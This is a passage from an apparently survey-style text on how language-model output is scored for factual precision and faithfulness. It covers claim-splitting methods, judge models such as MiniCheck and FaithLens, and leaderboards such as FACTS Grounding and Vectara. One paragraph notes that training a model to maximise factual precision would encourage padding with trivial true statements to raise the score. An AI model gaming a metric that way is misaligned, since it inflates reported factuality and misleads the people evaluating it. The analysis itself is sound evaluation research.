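Splitting a text more finely makes errors easier to locate, but each fact keeps less of the original sentence. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that promises customers a full refund if they cancel their subscription within one week. A splitter that drops the condition produces "Customers will receive a full refund", which the original sentence does not promise.

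Splitting can also drop numbers and attributions, so that the judge checks a different claim from the one in the text. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, tried a FActScore-style prompt on claims about climate change. It dropped the number from a claim about "1,000 years", and it turned a report of what people "said they thought" into a statement of what they believed.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the choice between small facts and whole claims with this sentence: "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." RefChecker, an earlier system, breaks text into triples of subject, relation and object. One of its triples is only that France has a population of 64.5 million. A source that counts the overseas departments would give a higher figure, so a judge could reject the triple even though the original sentence was right. VeriScore keeps the whole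 sentence as a single all-or-nothing claim.

TriQua, their own method, uses a triple for the main statement and attaches "qualifiers" to it, here one for the date and one for the exclusion. The judge sees all the parts together and must name the ones that fail, and each part counts separately towards the score. If the year were the only mistake, the three methods would give these results:

| Method | What it checks | Main statement keeps its context? | Score if only the year is wrong |
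|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Three separate triples | No | 2/3 |
| VeriScore | One sentence | Yes | 0/1 |
| TriQua | One triple with two qualifiers | Yes | 2/3 |

Liu and colleagues tested TriQua, VeriScore and RefChecker on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies with human labels from the FActScore study, using five language models to do the splitting and judging. TriQua's scores correlated with the human scores at about 0.9. Its score for a single biography was off by 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points on average, depending on the language model, compared with 8.7 to 9.0 points for VeriScore and 8.5 to 10.1 for RefChecker.

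TriQua was therefore the closest with every language model, but its lead over VeriScore was less than one point. Plain triples did nearly as well, and with one of the five models they correlated better with the human scores than TriQua did. Triples suit biographies, since many biographical statements are as simple as a birthplace or a job. The differences were larger on answers to LongFact's questions, which include abstract topics. According to two automatic judges, about 98% of TriQua's facts followed from the original text, compared with 96% to 97% of VeriScore's and 91% to 93% of RefChecker's. VeriScore's claims were the easiest to understand on their own, but sometimes because it had added information that was not in the text.

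Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's 2025 framework, assesses splits by similar tests and adds a third, coverage, or whether the facts together include every claim in the text. Poor coverage can inflate a model's score, because the judge never checks a false statement that the splitter leaves out.

The usual remedy for lost context is decontextualisation, which rewrites each fact to include the context it needs, but this partly undoes the split. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) credits DnDScore, a 2025 measure by Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, with spelling out this conflict. DnDScore resolves it by having the judge consider the context when checking each atomic fact.

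In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) try to work out how much context a fact needs. A "molecular" fact must make clear, on its own, which people, places and events it is about, and add as little context as possible to do so. Between two possible additions, they choose the one that leaves more documents able to support the fact. "Jason Martin, a rugby player" is better than "Jason Martin, a former player for the North Queensland Cowboys", because more pages about Martin will mention rugby than that club.

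Adding too much context to a fact also causes errors. In one of Gunjal and Durrett's examples, "The album was released in 2018" became the claim that the compilation album *Blackpink in Your Area* was released in 2018. If a source confirms the date but never mentions that the album is a compilation, the longer claim fails, and a reader will wrongly conclude that the date was the problem. To create this situation, Gunjal and Durrett had a language model write articles that supported every fact in an answer except one. Checking the results by hand, they found the problem in 1.7% of 812 claims with SAFE's rewriting prompt and 9.6% with a less restrictive one. At the higher rate, a 30-fact biography would contain about three such claims.

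### Trivial and repeated facts inflate the score

Precision counts every fact equally, so true but trivial facts can raise it. Suppose the splitter also extracted from the Curie answer that Curie was a person, that she was born and that she died. The encyclopedia entry supports all three, so precision rises from 5/7 (71%) to 8/10 (80%). The extra facts raise F1@K too.

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compares how two methods split a vague paragraph about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. FActScore's method produces eight facts, including "The success of the Su-57 will depend on a variety of factors." VeriScore's method produces five and omits the sentence about success. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o label the errors in many such splits and found the same pattern, with FActScore's method tending to split too far and VeriScore's tending to lose context.

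Core, a filter that Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, addresses the padding after the split and before the scoring. According to Hu and colleagues, it keeps only the key facts by using mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A reader who asked for a biography learns almost nothing from "Curie was a person" but a good deal from "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911". Removing the three padding facts from the example would bring the score back down to 71%.

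Repeated facts can raise or lower a score, as they did for the sentence about Ylona Garcia's TV shows. Wanner and colleagues noticed that FActScore's prompt often produces facts that each restate the previous one and add a detail, so one detail can count several times.

TriQua merges repeated parts before counting. For instance, one sentence says that the footballer Ronaldo played for the Brazilian club Corinthians, where he won two competitions. TriQua may represent this as two victories, each with the qualifier that he played for Corinthians, which makes four parts for three pieces of information. Merging the repeats reduced TriQua's average error by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, so accidental repetition seems to add little error in biographies. Such repetition isn't very common either. When Tran and colleagues used a FActScore-style prompt on 100 compound sentences, 5.7% of the resulting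 facts were near-copies of others.

These figures come from text whose writers had no reason to pad it. Training a model to maximise factual precision would encourage padding, because the easiest way to raise the score is to add safe, obvious statements.

### True facts can add up to a false text

Checking facts one at a time also assumes that a text is true if all its parts are. Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. Encouraged by the prize, she began to study radioactivity." A splitter might return two facts, that Curie won the prize in 1911 and that she studied radioactivity. Both are true, so the text scores 100%. But Curie began that research in the 1890s, and it was the reason she won the prize.

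Splitting a text into atomic facts can hide an error in the link between two events, because neither fact contains the link. MontageLie, a 2025 benchmark, targets this weakness with misleading stories made by rearranging true statements. Hu and colleagues examined texts that a judge got right when it read them whole but wrong after they were split. The errors they found included missing logical relationships, such as cause, comparison and contrast.

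Some splitters discard causal links by design. CREDENCE, Tran and colleagues' splitting system, prompts its model to turn "A because B" into "A" and "B". In one of their examples, "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" becomes one claim about the crash and one about the website. This split scores perfectly on their measures of how finely a sentence is divided and how many of its names and numbers are kept. But if the website had gone offline for some other reason, both claims would still pass a fact-check.

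A splitter could keep the causal link as a separate fact, such as "The crash caused the website to go offline", if the text states it. This doesn't work when the text only implies the link by putting two events side by side. Context that the text leaves out is even harder to preserve. *The Warrant Gap* uses the label "undercutter" for evidence that supports a claim locally but would no longer support it once missing conditions or omitted facts were considered. Its method keeps this label but doesn't solve the problem of missing context.

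Shared names cause a similar failure. A swimmer and a footballer are both called Dick Hanley, and a model might mix their lives in one biography. Each fact is true of one of the two men, so a judge that checks the facts separately can find support for all of them. Chiang and Lee studied this problem in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), using biographies that language models wrote about people with shared names. They propose D-FActScore, a version of FActScore that gives credit for a fact only if it's true of the person the surrounding text describes.

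Gunjal and Durrett used 726 claims from these biographies to test whether rewriting the facts would also help. They prompted GPT-4 Turbo to identify whether several people shared the name and what kind of detail, such as profession or year of birth, would tell them apart. The model then added that detail to the claim. A judge compared each claim with Wikipedia pages about everyone with that name. Its verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and, for supported claims, relied on the right person's page.

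| Form of the claim | Correct on supported claims | Correct on unsupported claims | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact, not rewritten | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| SAFE's rewriting | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Simple rewriting prompt | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| Molecular fact | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

Without rewriting, the judge caught fewer than a quarter of the unsupported claims. Rewriting claims as molecular facts worked best on these, but the judge still accepted about 61% of them. The simple prompt, which just asks a model to add context, was slightly more accurate overall, at 76.2% against 74.7% for molecular facts. The main advantage of molecular facts was that they were clearer and less cluttered. Gunjal and Durrett, who designed the molecular facts method, rated a small sample of 25 claims rewritten by each method, and found 13 of the molecular ones both unambiguous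 and minimal, compared with four from the simple prompt and six from SAFE.

### When does splitting help a judge?

A judge that only has to decide whether a whole claim is supported can also read the claim without splitting it into facts. Hu and colleagues compared the two approaches with several judges and several kinds of text. When they split a text, they searched for evidence on each fact separately, then combined the verdicts into one for the whole text. The results below show balanced accuracy on short claims from Wikipedia and longer ChatGPT answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%.

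| Texts | Judge | No splitting | VeriScore's method | WiCE's method | FActScore's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak judges and hurts strong ones. They argue that smaller claims are easier to judge, but each additional claim adds another chance of a bad search result or a faulty split. A strong judge gains little from the easier claims, and the extra errors still reduce its accuracy.

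The evidence that splitting hurts is stronger than the evidence that it helps. On Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck lost between three and nine points, while AlignScore, which was barely better than guessing before the split, gained at most two. How finely the text was split also mattered. On ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o mini gained two points with VeriScore's method, which produced about five claims per answer, and lost more than seven points with FActScore's, which produced nearly nine claims.

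Correcting the splits can recover some of that loss. Hu and colleagues had a language model identify the errors in each split and then redo it. With FActScore's splitting method, this raised accuracy on the ChatGPT answers from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the result without splitting. But on a set of political claims, it added only half a percentage point.

Combining the verdicts on individual facts can also introduce errors. A common rule is to accept a sentence only if every fact in it passes, so a true sentence split into more facts is more likely to be rejected by mistake. If a judge correctly accepts 95% of supported facts and its errors are independent, it would accept a true sentence with four facts 81% of the time, and one with ten facts only 60% of the time.

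Huang (2026), in *Atomic-SNLI*, found a loss of this kind on a standard test of entailment. Four models were 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points less accurate when they judged sentences fact by fact under such strict rules. Since 89% of the test sentences contained only one fact, accuracy on the rest fell by about six or seven points if the whole loss came from them. Huang suggests adding up the judge's probabilities for all the facts, so that one mistaken verdict can't decide the result, and training judges on single facts. With both changes, one small model's accuracy on sentences with three facts was 86.6%, up from 76.5% without the training. On sentences with four facts, its accuracy fell from 88% to 72%, though there were only 25 of them.

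*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the judge of that name, reports that splitting a text into atomic facts and requiring every fact to pass made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed results for specialised judges. Splitting also multiplied the cost by two to four, and the paper recommends against it until it clearly improves accuracy.

More recent models haven't reversed this result. Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on difficult claims that came with evidence. A large open model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 86.2 (F1) on undivided claims, 85.9 with TriQua, 83.6 with VeriScore and 81.1 with RefChecker. A smaller model from the same family scored 87.6 on undivided claims and 83.5 with TriQua. TriQua rejected too many claims, because a whole claim failed if any part of it did. Liu and colleagues point out that the test favours direct checking, because the judge already has the evidence.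 On the open web, a search for a narrow claim might find better evidence than a search for a long sentence.

CREDENCE has the most favourable results for splitting. Tran and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to split claims from five fact-checking datasets, and a version of the same model to judge them. The table gives the share of claims that the judge classified correctly as supported or refuted:

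| Dataset | No splitting | CREDENCE | FActScore-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (general claims) | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth (health) | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact (science) | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

CREDENCE's splits raised scores on every dataset, though only slightly on FEVER, while the FActScore-style prompt lowered the score on CovidFact by almost 20 points. Tran and colleagues explain the large gain on SciFact with a pair of claims about the gene APOE4. Each claim describes three effects of the gene. The first two are the same in both claims and well supported, but for the third, one claim says the gene delays the degeneration of certain neurons and the other says it causes it. The judge accepted both claims when it read them whole. After splitting, it rejected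 the false claim because the well-supported parts no longer hid the error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same failure in its error analysis, where a judge accepted multi-part claims on partial evidence.

This mechanism probably doesn't explain the whole 26-point gain, though, because only 12% of the SciFact claims use a conjunction to join separate assertions. About two-thirds of the SciFact claims are also false, so a judge that rejected everything would score 66%, well above the 54% for undivided claims. Splitting may have helped partly by making the judge more likely to reject claims. The size of that effect depends on how the verdicts on the parts are combined, and Tran and colleagues describe two different rules. One takes a majority vote among the parts, and the other rejects a claim if any part fails.

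Whether splitting a claim helps also depends on the evidence supplied with each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compares giving each part its own matching evidence with giving every part the same evidence as the full claim. Splitting improved accuracy only when each part had matching evidence. Repeating the full claim's evidence didn't help on either of two datasets, one of them about COVID-19, and could make the verdicts worse.

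The best level of detail also depends on the judge. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that some judges performed better on facts of a different size from those FActScore's prompt produces. Its solution is a small component trained to choose how finely to split text for a particular judge. This may improve the verdicts, but two evaluations with different judges would then count different facts in the same text.

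## How is faithfulness to a document scored sentence by sentence?

Faithfulness scores avoid most of the trouble with splitting, because they usually check the text's own sentences. If the model worked from a known document, such as an article it had to summarise, the judge doesn't have to search for evidence either, and only has to decide whether the document supports each sentence.

The judge answers with a number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the document supports the sentence. A threshold t, usually 0.5, turns this number into a verdict v. The text's score is the share of sentences that pass. For a document D and a text with n sentences,

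pᵢ = P(D supports sentence i)

vᵢ = 1 if pᵢ > t, otherwise 0

score = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) ÷ n

Suppose a model summarises the short encyclopedia entry on Marie Curie like this:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in two sciences. She died in Paris in 1934.

A judge might give the three sentences 0.99, 0.97 and 0.08. The third scores low because, according to the entry, she died at Passy. Two of the three sentences pass, so the overall score is 67%.

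A measure can also average the probabilities without a threshold, take the lowest one, or require every sentence to pass. Suppose a second summary contains no errors but is worded so loosely that the judge gives its sentences lower probabilities of 0.70, 0.62 and 0.57.

| Rule | Summary with the wrong place of death | Loosely worded summary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences that pass | 67% | 100% |
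| Average probability | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Lowest probability | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Every sentence must pass | Fail | Pass |

The average probability ranks the summary with the error first, because wording close to the source raises the average. The other three rules rank the correct summary first. Requiring every sentence to pass also fails long texts much more often than short ones. If 6% of a model's sentences lack support and the errors are independent, about 17% of its three-sentence texts fail, compared with 71% of its 20-sentence texts.

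All four rules measure a kind of precision, so none of them penalises a summary for leaving things out.

### From questions to entailment

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) presents QAGS, a method that asks the same questions of the summary and the source and compares the answers. According to a survey, *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), one model writes questions whose answers are names and key phrases in the summary, such as "Where did Curie die?" A second model answers them from the source, and the score depends on how similar the answers are. If the answer is "Paris" in the summary but "Passy" in the source, the mismatch shows a reader which word is wrong. However, running several models for each summary takes a lot of computation.

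Entailment models offer a more direct check, but they had done badly on summaries. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, attributed this to a mismatch in length. The models had learned from pairs of sentences, and researchers were giving them whole documents. SummaC therefore splits the document into sentences too and compares every document sentence with every summary sentence. The result is a matrix of entailment scores, which might look like this for the first Curie summary:

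| | "Born in Warsaw in 1867" | "Nobel Prizes in two sciences" | "Died in Paris in 1934" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry's sentence on her birth | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Entry's sentence on her prizes | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Entry's sentence on her death | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest number in each column and averages them, which gives 0.68. The other version trains a small network to combine the numbers in each column. This second version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets, five points higher than earlier methods.

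Researchers usually test a judge against human labels using balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on supported sentences and its accuracy on unsupported ones. Ordinary accuracy is misleading because most sentences are supported. If 90 out of 100 sentences are supported, a judge that accepts every sentence has 90% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

AlignScore, from 2023, splits the document into chunks of about 350 tokens and scores each sentence of the text being checked against each chunk, according to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024). It then averages the sentences' best scores. Its developers trained it on data from seven language tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase.

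### Training MiniCheck

*MiniCheck* argues that such judges still overlook some of the facts in a long sentence and struggle when the evidence for a fact is in more than one place. Large collections of real errors with human labels are expensive to make, so *MiniCheck* uses GPT-4 to generate training examples that target both weaknesses.

One of their two methods starts with a claim written by a person and builds documents around it. Take the claim "Curie won two Nobel Prizes and died at the age of 66":

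1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts, here the two prizes and the age at death.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination. For the age, these could be "Curie was born in November 1867" and "Curie died in July 1934".
3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all of these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another version with one sentence left out, such as the date of birth. If a further check confirms that the remaining information doesn't establish the age, this document becomes an example that does not support the claim.
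5. The researchers form shorter claims from subsets of the facts. The document without the birth date still supports "Curie won two Nobel Prizes".

The same claim therefore appears with documents that support it and documents that don't, and the same document appears with both supported and unsupported claims. A judge can't label these pairs correctly by checking whether the claim sounds plausible or whether the topic matches.

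The other method starts with a real document and divides it into three parts. GPT-4 writes a one-sentence summary of each part. The researchers then remove each part's sentences one at a time and check which facts in its summary are no longer supported. They also compare each summary with the other two parts, which may support some of its facts in different words.

These methods produced about 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset, choosing ones that earlier models had got wrong. They trained several small models on the combined data, and the best has 770 million parameters.

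LLM-AggreFact combines ten existing datasets into a benchmark for models that check claims against documents. Each item has a document, a claim and a human label of "supported" or "unsupported". The "unsupported" label covers both claims the document contradicts and claims it doesn't mention, because contradictions were rare. Nearly all the claims come from real model output, with no errors added on purpose.

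| Kind of text | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles | AggreFact's CNN and XSum sets |
| Summaries of interviews and meetings | TofuEval's two sets |
| Answers from language models and search engines, with retrieved documents | ClaimVerify, LFQA, ExpertQA, REVEAL, Factcheck-GPT |
| Wikipedia sentences written by people, with the pages they cite | WiCE |

The test portion has about 13,000 items. All judges used a fixed threshold, without adjustments for each dataset:

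| Judge | Average balanced accuracy | Cost of judging the test set |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, trained version | 62.1% | $0.85 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |

MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. The training data seems to have mattered more than the type of model. AlignScore had already been trained on 4.7 million examples, but training it further on the researchers' 14,000 new ones raised its balanced accuracy from 70.4% to 72.7%. SummaC's trained version did worse here than its simpler version, although it had done better in 2021.

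The averages combine datasets with very different scores. GPT-4 scored 87.8% on REVEAL but only 59.2% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts, and MiniCheck's results were similar. A judge's average on LLM-AggreFact therefore poorly predicts how well it will do on a particular kind of text.

### Judges in 2025 and 2026

MiniCheck returns a score but no explanation. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give both a verdict and an explanation. They had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for existing training examples, and discarded any with the wrong verdict. They also removed explanations that didn't make the model they were training more confident in the correct answer, and kept only examples that helped with a varied set of other cases. In a final stage of reinforcement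 learning, FaithLens received one reward for a correct verdict and another if its explanation led an untrained model to the correct verdict.

The test used 11 datasets from a newer version of LLM-AggreFact and a twelfth, HoVer, whose claims require several steps of reasoning. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

| Judge | Average macro-F1 | HoVer only |
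|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | 80.0 |
| MiniCheck, newer 7-billion-parameter version | 80.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| AlignScore | 75.6 | 73.3 |

FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is negligible, but it cost about $0.10 for 1,200 items, while GPT-5.2 cost $15.30. Removing the filtering clearly lowered the average, to 81.2. These numbers aren't comparable with MiniCheck's 2024 results because the metric is different and the test set is a cleaned version that omits many of the ambiguous and mislabelled items.

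In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (October 2026), Liu, Xue and colleagues tested decision models, a newer kind of judge that chooses from a fixed list of verdicts and gives a probability for each, without writing any text. For faithfulness, they used 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, a larger collection of texts that models wrote from supplied material, and judged each response as a whole. Two decision models, Perplexity Decider and jev, matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in balanced accuracy, but the three made very different errors. The last column below applies their error rates to a hypothetical set of responses, 10% of which contain a hallucination.

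| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinations missed | Faithful responses flagged | Hallucination rate the judge would report if the true rate were 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | 20.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | 35.3% |

Three judges with nearly the same balanced accuracy would thus give hallucination rates of 10%, 21% and 35% for the same model. Perplexity Decider's estimate is close to the true rate only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out at that rate. It would still miss almost a third of the bad responses, so GPT-6 Sol would be better for someone who wants to catch as many as possible and has time to review the false alarms.

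Changing the threshold is unlikely to fix a judge that is confidently wrong. Across five kinds of hallucination, GPT-6 Sol was at least 90% confident in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included an average of 69% of its errors. Using a second judge helped more. Balanced accuracy on RAGTruth rose to 84.6% when Perplexity Decider passed its least certain cases to another decision model, still at a small fraction of GPT-6 Sol's cost. Newer models aren't always better judges. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, reached only 64.0% on the same test.

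### From verdicts to rankings

Two public leaderboards use verdicts like these to rank models. Both judge whole responses, so a single unsupported statement can make a response fail.

Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding with 1,719 tasks. Each consists of a document and a request that can be met using the document, such as answering a question or writing a summary. Documents can be up to 32,000 tokens long, roughly a short book (*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, 2025). The task writers avoided requests that need creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge. Of the tasks, 860 are public and 859 private (*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*, 2025). Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, keeps the private ones and runs the leaderboard (Google DeepMind, 2025).

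The judges first disqualify any response that fails to address the request, so a model can't score well with one safe sentence. They then decide whether the document fully supports the response. In the first version, the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the score was the average across all three judges and all tasks.

The judges come from different companies because a model can rate its own answers too highly. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models rate one another's answers to 596 prompts and compared the ratings with those of trained people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than equally good answers from other models, and they also favoured models from the same family. Averaging over three judges reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If each judge favours its own company's models by six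 points, those models gain two points on average, while a model from a fourth company gains none.

The second version of FACTS Grounding has the same tasks but newer judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives these results, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Share of responses accepted |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% ± 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% ± 2.1 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% ± 2.3 |

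The scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are too close to rank, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher than both. By March 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest listed GPT-5.2 first, with 76.2%. Even the best model failed about a quarter of the tasks, though it may have failed some of them for not addressing the request.

Changing the judges probably had a large effect. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page lists a score of 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first version of the benchmark, almost 14 points higher than the released model's score on the second version. Both versions used the same tasks, though the preview and the released model may differ somewhat, and Google reported the first score itself.

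The other leaderboard belongs to Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents. In late 2025, Vectara replaced its original set of 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are complex documents, such as technical manuals. Vectara asks each model to summarise every article, and its detection model, HHEM, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. The hallucination rate is the share of a model's summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals don't count towards this rate, so Vectara also publishes an "answer rate" to show which models skip the hard articles.

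The small, inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at the launch, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's strongest model at the time, had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. The rates were much higher than on the old articles, where the best models had become hard to tell apart. According to DEV.co's profile of the project, *hallucination-leaderboard*, the leaderboard was last updated in May 2026 and covers more than 100 models.

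Vectara's ranking depends on a single judge, and outsiders can't fully reproduce it because the articles and the current HHEM are private. FaithJudge, an alternative, gives its judge examples of errors that people have marked in other summaries of the same articles. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 15.9% for GPT-4o and 20.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-72B.

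### Long sentences and scattered evidence

A sentence can score zero even when the document supports most of its facts. *MiniCheck* gives an example from an interview about which problems airlines can control. A model wrote in its summary that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the interview disagreed about labour but said of weather, "I understand." The sentence scores zero because only three of its four atomic facts are supported.

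A score can therefore change with punctuation. If the first two sentences of the Curie summary were joined with "and", only one of the two resulting sentences would be supported, and the score would fall from 67% to 50%. A low score also doesn't show which part of a long sentence is wrong. FaithLens's explanations help with this. In a comparison on 120 items, people found them more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, with the rest tied.

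Scattered evidence causes the opposite problem, where a judge rejects a sentence that the document supports. Suppose a summary says, "Curie was born in Warsaw and died at Passy." The entry gives the two places in separate sentences, and neither sentence entails the whole claim. Both numbers in SummaC's column would be low, so their maximum would be too. AlignScore can handle this if the two sentences are in the same chunk, but not if they are pages apart.

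MiniCheck's training addresses this weakness, but only over short distances. Its generated documents average fewer than 200 words, and the researchers note that LLM-AggreFact doesn't test evidence spread far apart or across several documents. The leaderboards, by contrast, use documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Vectara found higher hallucination rates for longer articles. Models may make more mistakes on long articles, or HHEM may fail to find the evidence, and the rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

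Judging each sentence alone can also remove the context needed to understand it, as with a sentence that begins with "he". The MiniCheck paper tested the effect of this by having GPT-4 rewrite claims to make sense on their own, which changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in each of seven datasets. The rewriting did not improve accuracy, which stayed the same for GPT-4 as a judge and fell by 0.6 points for the MiniCheck model. A judge can usually guess who "he" is when the document and the sentence are about the same thing.

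### Sentences that need outside knowledge

An article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus says he first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A model's summary says Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times. The claim is true, and a golf fan would say the article supports it, because Masters winners receive a green jacket. A reader who doesn't know that would find no mention of six Masters wins in the article.

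Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, created a separate category, Out-Dependent, for sentences that need outside knowledge to verify. A sentence is Out-Dependent if the document alone does not entail it, but the document and knowledge about the world together do. They collected 412 summaries by several models, containing 2,044 sentences. Two graduate students labelled the sentences and had to cite a reliable web page for every Out-Dependent label.

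| Category | Meaning | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | The document states everything in the sentence | A jet's black box, opened in Moscow on Friday | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | The sentence follows from the document by inference | Eugene isn't the first host city chosen without bids, since the article mentions that Osaka was too | 13% |
| Out-Dependent | The sentence follows only with outside knowledge | Nicklaus's six Masters wins | 9% |
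| Ambiguous | Different readings get different labels | A factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", where the year could date the protests or the move | Under 1% |
| Fabricated | Neither the document nor outside knowledge supports the sentence | A golfer's two holes-in-one "tying the record", which was for all five scored that day | 12% |
| Contradicting | The document entails the opposite | Conor McGregor's eighth title defence, which was really his opponent's | About 3% |

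The small remainder states no facts, such as an offer to provide more information.

For GPT-5, about 6% of sentences were fabricated or contradicted the document, and another 16% were Out-Dependent or ambiguous. A strict judge that rejects all of these would report a rate of about 22%, while a lenient one would report 6%. The rate depends just as much on whether it counts sentences or whole summaries. The summaries averaged five sentences, so if 6% of sentences were unfaithful and the errors were independent, about 27% of summaries would contain at least one unfaithful sentence.

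The models did not rank by age or general ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, had the lowest share of unfaithful sentences (3%), and the small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest (32%).

Ding and colleagues also tested judges on this data. For the main comparison they left out the Out-Dependent and ambiguous sentences, so these results are for the clearer cases:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Share of unfaithful sentences caught |
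|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with the web pages from the labelling | 83.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 64.7% |
| Lynx, a specialised 70-billion-parameter model | 66.1% | 38.7% |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 60.8% | 25.7% |

MiniCheck caught only about a quarter of the unfaithful sentences, even though it does well on LLM-AggreFact. GPT-5's result may be slightly inflated, because it was one of five models that flagged possible labelling errors for the annotators to review.

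On the full set of categories, the general language models mostly mislabelled Out-Dependent sentences as faithful. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models don't detect when they are using their own knowledge. For example, a model can use background knowledge to equate "six green jackets" with "six Masters wins", even though the article never made the connection.

With access to the web pages, GPT-5 labelled more than 60% of the sentences as explicitly supported, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. Someone checking a summary could therefore use the finer categories to concentrate on the other 40% or so, accepting a small risk of error in the explicitly supported sentences.

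### Faithfulness or obedience?

The model's instructions make the green-jacket case harder to interpret. Vectara's prompt restricts models to the passage and includes the lines "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Ding and colleagues used an older Vectara prompt with a similar rule. A model that mentions the Masters has broken the rule without inventing anything. Fan and colleagues raised this objection, that a faithfulness test partly measures whether a model follows instructions.

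Fabricated and contradicting sentences, which are errors under any instructions, made up 6% of GPT-5's sentences. A different prompt might have allowed most of the other 16%. Vectara's single hallucination rate doesn't separate the two kinds. Strong models may get poor results on its leaderboard partly because they add more of what they know, but the rates aren't enough to confirm this, and some of the additions may be wrong.

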